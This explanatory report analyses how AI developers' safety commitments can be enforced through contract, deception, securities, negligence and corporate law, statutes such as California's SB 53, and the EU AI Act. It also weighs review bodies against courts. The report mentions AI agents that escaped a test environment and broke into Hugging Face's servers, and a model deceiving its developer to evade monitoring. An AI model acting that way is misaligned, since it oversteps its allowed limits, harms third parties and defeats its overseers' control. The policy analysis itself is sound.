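# AI developers' safety commitments: enforcement in court or review by an oversight body

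## What AI developers have promised, and who can hold them to it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish statements about how they will test those models, protect them from theft and misuse, and decide whether to release them. A safety commitment is a developer's public statement that it will take or avoid some action, sometimes only under stated conditions, to limit the risks of its models. A safety framework is the document that sets out a developer's commitments on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Developers began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023, and California law now requires the largest developers to follow theirs. An open question is how far courts should enforce such commitments, and how far a review body, inside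 or outside the company, should judge them instead.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI treated it as "High" in cybersecurity capability, a first for one of the company's launches. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, and OpenAI could not rule out the possibility. Fortune (2026) reported that day that OpenAI had promised not to release a model rated High before putting safeguards in place.

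A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what a High cyber rating calls for, including security controls, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal deployment. Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking its promise. The company called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only where high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found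 no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column of required safeguards has no such condition. On the text alone, the Midas Project seems to have the stronger reading, though a reader could reasonably use the risk description to decide when the safeguards apply. Either way, the text alone cannot settle the dispute. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on proxies, while the Midas Project points out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. Because the disputed line concerns large-scale internal deployment, an outsider would also need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model.

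Anyone may object in public to a developer's conduct, and the Midas Project did so using published documents. California's attorney general had the power to act, but the office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If it had found a violation, the penalties could have run into millions of dollars. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability to AI governance. Under this account, outsiders must be able to observe what the company did, a competent body must be able to make the company justify it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. In February the public had part of the information, and the company justified its conduct in the press, where it could choose how much to answer.

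A commitment is legally enforceable if a court can order compliance or impose a penalty at the request of someone entitled to sue. Public enforcement is when a government official or agency sues, such as an attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. An example is California's November 2026 suit over OpenAI's safety claims, which the Associated Press (2026) reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*.

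Review is separate from enforcement and can happen whether or not a court is involved. A developer's own staff, officers, directors or trustees conduct internal review. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. An outside organisation conducts external review, whether the developer hires it, the developer's trustees choose it or a law requires it. OpenAI's framework also provides for outside testing of models and safeguards, but only where OpenAI deems that a deployment warrants it.

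### Procedures, outcomes and conditional restraints

Some safety commitments are much easier to check than others. Many are commitments to follow a procedure. In July 2023, seven companies told the White House that they would publish a report on every significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations and the safety evaluations they had run. Anthropic's current policy adds a timetable, with a risk report due every three to six months. Without access to the model, an outsider can still check whether such reports were published and whether they met any deadline. This shows whether the developer took the promised steps, but not whether the decision that followed was sound.

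Even commitments to follow a procedure can be disputed. In September 2026 the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had failed to assign its new models to the risk tiers in a second framework, which the company had published that May. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of Fortune's reporting, that framework has tiers from one to three in each of four risk categories. The group found no tiers in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it complies with the law and publishes its assessments. It had rated the models under the older Preparedness Framework. The two sides disagree about whether one set of ratings can replace the other, which a judge could decide by reading the documents.

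A commitment to an outcome is much harder to check. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no number for "sufficiently". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient by considering the model's capabilities, the evidence on the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. To prove that OpenAI had broken this promise, someone would have to show that a catastrophe that had not happened was too likely, and OpenAI would have the best evidence.

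In a conditional restraint, the developer promises to stop or wait if a certain condition is met. For example, if a model reaches "Critical", the level above High in OpenAI's framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. People can dispute whether the condition was met and, if it was, whether the company stopped.

Both disputes arose in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading, the system involved had reached Critical. OpenAI first applied that label to a model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned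 against OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objected that the company had by then resumed its largest training run without writing any Critical standard into the framework. OpenAI had, however, listed the protections it was applying to Astra. The disagreement is over whether "specified" means specified in advance for all models, or for the model at hand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also reports that the company paused internal training and withheld a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

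Real commitments often mix these kinds. The rule on High models is written as a restraint, barring release until the safeguards are ready, but the test of readiness is an outcome. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the overall risk is not meaningfully greater, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

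### From the White House pledges to the first statutes

The first joint commitments date from 21 July 2023, when the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight of them. These included promises to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine observed that the announcement contained no enforcement terms, but warned that a company that broke a public promise might face action from the FTC, which has powers over deceptive business practices.

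Company frameworks followed within weeks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had proposed them that year, and Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had written one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

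All twelve policies contain measures to prevent misuse of a released model and some provision for accountability. Fewer contain the most demanding promises, with nine setting conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. All twelve also include a procedure for revising the policy, so a developer can change a commitment it finds inconvenient. An outsider checking whether the developer kept its word must therefore first establish which version was in force.

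Governments then began to build on these documents. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A code of practice under the European Union's AI Act commits its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, whereas California left most of the framework's content to the companies. Johnston, whose group has accused OpenAI of violating the California law, told Nolan that it sets a low floor because a company may choose its own plan and amend it as needed, as long as it neither violates the plan nor lies about it.

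OpenAI responded with the second framework, whose tiers the Midas Project looked for. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses the company's obligations under SB 53 and the European code. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found several commitments only in the older document, including those to halt at Critical and to work with outside testers. The group says the penalties in SB 53 apply to the newer one. If so, the statute makes only some of OpenAI's safety commitments binding, and the rest are in places stricter.

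### Whether a promise binds, and who judges it

Whether a commitment is legally binding is a separate question from who judges whether the developer kept it, though discussions tend to conflate the two. Some binding commitments are judged by a court and others by the developer itself, and the same is true of voluntary commitments.

| | Insiders judge | Outsiders judge |
|---|---|---|
| **A law or an agreement with the state makes the commitment binding** | OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, with a board committee that can halt releases | The duty under SB 53 to follow one's own framework, with penalties that the attorney general can seek |
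| **No such law or agreement does** | OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical, with company leaders deciding and a board committee overseeing | Testing of OpenAI's models and safeguards by outside organisations, where OpenAI sees a need for it |

According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained twenty concessions when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Directors must consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board reviews those decisions and can stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally requested a delay twice. OpenAI made these commitments to state officials, but part-time board members apply them from day to day, and all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the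 company they oversee.

The example in the lower-right cell is the weakest of the four, because OpenAI chooses when to call in outsiders and its own advisory group then weighs what they find. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is a stronger example, since it is voluntary but provides for an outside auditor. The line between the rows is also less firm than it looks in the table. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers noted in 2023 that deception law, which penalises misleading statements by businesses, may apply to a promise that no statute makes binding.

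Some people would leave AI developers' safety commitments legally unenforced and have a review body with technical knowledge and access to the company judge whether developers keep them. Others want courts to be able to order compliance or impose a penalty when a developer breaks a safety promise it made to the public. A middle position is that the law should require competent review and honest disclosure. Courts would enforce those duties, while reviewers would judge whether the developer's safety decisions were sound.

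## How existing law already reaches a voluntary commitment

When seven AI companies made joint commitments in July 2023, the White House stressed that they were voluntary, and some advocacy groups and members of Congress asked for enforceable rules. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a post by the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the FTC could already enforce the commitments. A commitment is voluntary if no law compelled the company to make it, but its legal effect once made depends on the body of law and on who is suing.

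OpenAI's disputed promise in its Preparedness Framework to halt development at the Critical capability threshold until it has "specified" adequate safeguards is a useful test of how existing law applies to voluntary commitments. No court has ruled on that promise, so its enforceability can only be judged from general legal doctrine.

### Contract and promissory estoppel

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which means that each side gives something in exchange. If one side breaks the contract, the other can sue for its losses and, occasionally, for an order to perform. A public safety framework rarely qualifies as a contract, because the developer addresses it to everybody, asks for nothing in return and keeps the power to change it. Contract lawyers call a promise "illusory" if its maker can withdraw it at will. In 2004 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed a contract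 claim by passengers of Northwest Airlines, which had given their data to NASA despite the privacy policy on its website. The judge held that a general statement of company policy was not a contract, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read the policy.

Employees have a better argument for enforcing a company's commitment, because they give their work in exchange for it. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, once promised its managers job security for as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that the company could end the policy after a reasonable time, on reasonable notice, if it did not interfere with vested benefits. A company policy can therefore be part of a contract even if the company can later revise it.

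Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce some promises without consideration. The claimant must show a clear promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The court then enforces the promise only as far as justice requires. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman asked Yahoo to take down fake profiles her former boyfriend had posted, and a Yahoo employee said she would take care of it. The federal appeals court for the western states let a claim based on that assurance proceed, but added that a general policy of monitoring content would not have been enough.

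OpenAI's promise to halt looks much more like the general policy than like the assurance to Barnes. A claimant would have to show that she acted on the promise, perhaps by moving her firm's systems onto OpenAI's products, and that she lost money because training continued. Someone whom the training only put at risk has no such claim. OpenAI could make the promise a contract term by including it in an agreement with a customer or an investor, but publishing it is not enough to make it one.

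Elon Musk could argue reliance more strongly than almost anyone, because he gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He later accused its leaders of breaking a promise to keep it a nonprofit. His first suit, filed in a California state court in February 2024, included claims for breach of contract and promissory estoppel. He withdrew it and sued in federal court that August. By the end of the trial, the claims left to decide were breach of charitable trust (the misuse of property given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

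Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. He said he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early workings should have known far sooner. Musk announced an appeal, but the judge thought it would be difficult because the date the time limits expired was a question of fact. iTnews' *OpenAI defeats Elon Musk's lawsuit* quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

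Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI's founding promises were binding or whether the company broke them, so the verdict is weak evidence that such promises have no legal force. It does point to a practical difficulty, since someone close enough to a company to rely on its promises may also notice early that the company is abandoning them.

### Deception law

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone in particular relied on the statement. Most contract and estoppel claims over a company's published policy would fail on those two requirements.

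According to Kelley Drye, the FTC can act on a promise whether it appears in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum. The FTC looks at the "net impression" the promise leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful drafting does not necessarily protect the company. The FTC has brought many cases against businesses that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary programme for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

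The FTC has also brought a case over a company's claim to follow an industry code. In 2012 it alleged that Google had placed tracking cookies in Apple's Safari browser after telling users that it would not. One count concerned Google's claim to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose members promise to disclose how they collect data. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability.

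The payment was that large because Google was already under a 2011 FTC order that prohibited such misstatements. A company with no earlier order usually faces no civil penalty for a first deception under Section 5. The FTC can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if it disobeys. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency has also had more difficulty recovering money for consumers. Most of its privacy cases end in settlements, as Kelley Drye concedes, so judges have tested the legal theory behind them less often than the number of cases suggests.

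An ordinary reader could easily take OpenAI's sentence to mean that training stops when a model becomes Critical. Under the net-impression test, that would count against the company's more technical reading of "specified". The sentence is less clearly material, since few people choose a chatbot because of a clause about halting development. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, but OpenAI could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its customers never saw the sentence.

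Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, though the states have nearly identical statutes. The agency confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official said the inquiry concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). As of the next day, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

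In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials and documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which relies on Axios for the details. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies claimed with what they did. The day before the subpoenas, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. California's suit in November also includes a claim about misleading safety statements.

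### Securities law

Investors can sue over false statements too. To win damages under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, a buyer or seller of shares must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that the investor relied on it and lost money when the truth came out. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own case and seek penalties without proving that any investor relied on the statement.

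Many lawsuits over a company's stated principles fail because courts find the statements immaterial. Courts reason that phrases such as "committed to safety" wouldn't affect a sensible investor's decisions, because every company uses them and nobody can prove them false. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive broke the code of conduct he had publicly promoted. A federal appeals court dismissed their suit in 2017, holding that a code of conduct is inherently aspirational.

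Lawsuits over specific statements are more likely to proceed. Massey Energy, a coal company, had cited accident rates when describing its safety record to investors. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. In 2012 a federal court in West Virginia allowed a shareholder suit to proceed because the investors had identified factual statements that evidence could contradict.

OpenAI's promise to halt is more specific than a slogan because it names a condition and an action. Because the promise concerns the future, an investor would have to show that OpenAI did not mean it when it was made, or that the company later claimed to be complying when it knew it was not. The claim would be easier to prove if OpenAI repeated the promise in the prospectus for a public offering, which news reports in May 2026 said it was preparing. A company is liable for material misstatements in its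 registration statement, which includes the prospectus, even if it made them innocently.

### Negligence

A negligence claim does not require a promise. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a harm that the law compensates. A safety commitment is relevant as evidence of what reasonable care was.

Courts often judge whether a company acted reasonably by looking at what similar companies do. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes how a voluntary practice can become a standard. Companies adopt it to address a recognised risk, experts come to regard it as sound, and it becomes common, though not necessarily universal. A lawyer can then cite it against a developer that did not follow it. Wildeford draws on a paper by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung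 that considers three cases: a company carelessly develops an AI that produces a destructive computer worm, a system pursues its goals in harmful ways, and a developer fails to guard against malicious users.

Neither following an industry's custom nor departing from it settles whether a developer was negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios, but the court still found the owner at fault, reasoning that a whole industry may take less care than prudence requires. A developer therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Also, not every published promise amounts to a custom, and several companies' policies contain no conditions for halting development.

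Many courts, including California's, let jurors consider a defendant's internal safety rules as evidence, but tell them that breaking those rules does not by itself prove negligence. In some cases, a promise can also create a legal duty. A person who undertakes to protect others may owe them reasonable care if they relied on the undertaking or if carrying it out carelessly increased the danger.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the break-in of July 2026, it could use the Critical clause to show that OpenAI had foreseen a model capable of serious cyberattacks and had identified a precaution. It would still have to show that the model involved had reached Critical by then, which OpenAI has not accepted, and that a halt would have prevented the attack. Purely financial losses are also hard to recover in negligence. However, OpenAI could not blame the agents, because section 1714.46 of California's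 Civil Code, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

Negligence law compensates people after they have been hurt, but it gives a worried member of the public no way to enforce a promised halt before an accident.

### Directors' duties

Shareholders can also sue a company's directors. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central legal risks to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company.

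The standard is hard to meet because the shareholder must show bad faith, not just poor judgement. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim to proceed in a case about Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products carried listeria and killed three people. It did so because the complaint described a board with no committee, no regular discussion and no reporting procedure for food safety.

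OpenAI has a board committee that reviews safety decisions, so a claim that it had no system for overseeing safety would probably fail. A shareholder would instead need evidence that directors knew the halt condition had been met and deliberately let training continue. Even then, the claim could fail, because Delaware judges distinguish breaking the law from taking a business risk, and a board that departs from a purely voluntary policy has not necessarily broken the law.

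The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes it unlawful for a large developer to breach its own framework, so directors who knowingly allow a breach would be allowing an illegal act. They would also find it harder to claim ignorance, because the developer must let safety staff report dangers or violations anonymously and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report.

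OpenAI's directors answer to public officials as well, because a nonprofit controls the company and attorneys general supervise charities. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to ensure that AI was deployed safely, and that they would enforce this (quoted in Newsmax, *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths*, 2025). Their letter was about chatbots and vulnerable users, but the same argument would extend to a promise about dangerous models. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, an attorney general does not have to own stock or show a loss to the company.

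### Statutes that bind a developer to its own framework

Under SB 53, the state only has to prove that a large developer failed to comply with the framework it wrote, not that there was reliance, deception or injury. The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the company takes in response, its use of outside assessors and the risks from its internal use of models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of a listed kind, such as an AI evading its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.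 The law does not set a level of safety for any of the ten matters.

The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its framework. The amount depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

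The same round of amendments added an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception does not excuse a breach of the framework itself, so a developer that mistakenly announces that it followed its framework, but does so honestly and reasonably, avoids a penalty for the announcement and can still owe one for the breach.

A developer may change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The developer keeps most of its freedom to revise but can no longer make material changes quietly. A revision also does not by itself excuse a breach of the earlier version while that version was in force.

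The duty to report incidents is also limited. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury or fits another part of the definition. One such part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law.

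Sources disagree about how well the state can verify compliance with SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The enacted text is closer to ARI's description. Developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of internal risks, but they write those summaries themselves. The law is stronger on whistleblowers, because employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees.

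Whether private parties can enforce the framework is less settled than press accounts suggest. Only the California attorney general may sue for the civil penalty, but the legislature did not expressly exclude other remedies, and it added the new duties to existing law without replacing any of it. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people who have lost money or property sue over a business practice that violates another statute. A customer might use that law to seek an order that a developer follow its framework, though a court could decide that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general.

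New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, requires developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). The attorney general can sue, but the act creates no private right of action. New York State Senate's *A. 9449* (2026), a bill with the same penalty section, has a good-faith exception that, like California's, covers only statements. The bill also requires the developer to describe its approach "in detail" and to report a critical incident within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

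Federal action could displace these state laws. A presidential order of December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, defended it as a model for a national standard.

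In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act imposes duties directly on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter commits signatories to write, implement and update a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

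The duties in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act apply whether or not a company signs the voluntary code of practice. A signatory can use the code to show compliance, while a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. Only the European Commission enforces these duties. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. It must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine. The act has no good-faith exception like California's. Members of the public have no right to sue under these provisions, though businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission. A company can challenge its fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

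It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to halt counts as part of its framework under California's SB 53, because Not For Private Gain did not find it in the Frontier Governance Framework, the document OpenAI designates for California's purposes. Anthropic has likewise published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. California could still argue that the law defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that the Preparedness Framework meets this definition whatever OpenAI calls it. California would have a safer argument under the law's ban on misleading statements, which covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it appears. But the ban has a good-faith exception, and OpenAI's reading of "specified" might be reasonable enough to satisfy it.

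The promise to assign risk tiers is easier to enforce because it appears in the designated document. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, also report the Midas Project's claim that the designated framework lists loss of control as a risk to be rated, while the older framework has no assessment for it. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. If the Midas Project has read the documents correctly, the attorney general could enforce this promise without proving that anyone was deceived or harmed.

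In Europe, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the promise to halt counts, because OpenAI's public document only summarizes the framework it maintains under the code. Even without that promise, Article 55 gives the Commission a basis for asking whether continuing to train Astra was consistent with the duty to reduce systemic risk.

| Route | Who may sue | Remedy | Main obstacle | OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical |
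|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract and promissory estoppel** | A party to the contract, or a person who relied on the promise | Damages, occasionally an order to perform | No exchange, a power to revise, no provable reliance | Very weak unless written into an agreement |
| **Deception law** | The FTC under Section 5, states under their own laws | An order to stop, with federal penalties mainly for breach of an earlier order | Showing that the claim mattered to consumers | Plausible, if ordinary readers expected training to stop |
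| **Securities law** | Investors who traded, the Securities and Exchange Commission | Damages or penalties | General language, and proof of knowledge or recklessness | Specific enough to argue over, but about the future |
| **Negligence** | A person who suffered harm | Damages | Proving that a halt would have prevented the harm | Evidence of a known precaution, useful only after an injury |
| **Directors' duties** | Shareholders on the company's behalf, attorneys general for a charity | Damages to the company, or court orders | Proof of bad faith in shareholder suits | Weak while a board committee reviews safety |
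| **SB 53 (California)** | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Which document counts as the framework | Uncertain, and stronger for the promise to assign tiers |
| **RAISE Act (New York, from 2027)** | The attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Which document counts as the framework | Uncertain for the same reason |
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | The European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Judging whether risk measures were adequate | Not needed, since the duty to reduce risk applies anyway |

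## The case for leaving commitments to a review body

People who would keep AI safety commitments out of court generally still want developers to be accountable. They want a reviewer who understands the models and can see inside the company, and they want the company to stay free to change a rule that turns out to be wrong. Anthropic has put much of this into practice. The company calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, a "voluntary framework". The policy sets out who drafts, criticises, approves and checks the company's judgements about catastrophic risk.

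In the same document, Anthropic suggests that, in the short run, independent bodies such as auditors might, by voluntary means, review developers' own arguments that their systems are safe and "enforce high quality standards". In the longer run, it would prefer outside bodies to oversee all the leading developers and decide whose arguments are adequate, and it accepts that this may take the form of national regulation. Anthropic is therefore mainly arguing for expert judgement over fixed rules, and only partly against the law.

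### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

The policy Anthropic published in 2023 consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a given capability level, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, includes measures to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

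Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model became a recommendation. The company also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead.

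Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea before joining Anthropic, led the rewrite. He gave his personal reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) on the day of the change, and Anthropic (2026) gave the company's in its announcement. Both argue that developers had made fixed commitments before the science could support them.

Biological risk is the main example. By 2025 Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025 and supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to imagine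 that a model would visibly cross a single line while governments could still be persuaded to act.

Karnofsky also thinks the old rules sometimes misdirected effort. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He warns that people carrying out a rule they find unreasonable may try to meet "its letter rather than its spirit".

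This objection does count against courts, because a judge would have to rely mostly on the wording of the commitment. In a suit over the ASL-3 security standard, the judge could ask whether Anthropic had installed the promised controls, but would struggle to decide whether the same engineers could have reduced more risk elsewhere. The objection is weaker against SB 53, which lets a developer openly replace a bad rule and only stops it from ignoring a rule it has kept. Karnofsky's argument does not require developers to be free to ignore rules they have kept.

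Another reason for the rewrite concerns honesty. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to adopt extremely expensive safeguards, including protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, or stop. Early in 2026 its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. RAND, a research institute, had called its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

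Anthropic's staff would have decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, and they had a strong incentive to find that it had not. Karnofsky felt that this incentive was distorting the company's risk assessments. A Risk Report is supposed to describe the danger whatever it is, and he expects its writers to find it easier to be candid because no finding automatically stops the company.

The objection applies more strongly to courts than to Anthropic's old policy, because the threat of a fine or court order would give a company even more reason to avoid finding that its model had crossed the threshold. But this distortion arises only because the company that faces the consequence also makes the finding. If an outside body made it instead, Anthropic could keep the serious consequence and remove much of the temptation, although it might still be tempted to withhold evidence. The law can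 also encourage honesty, as SB 53 does by penalising misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

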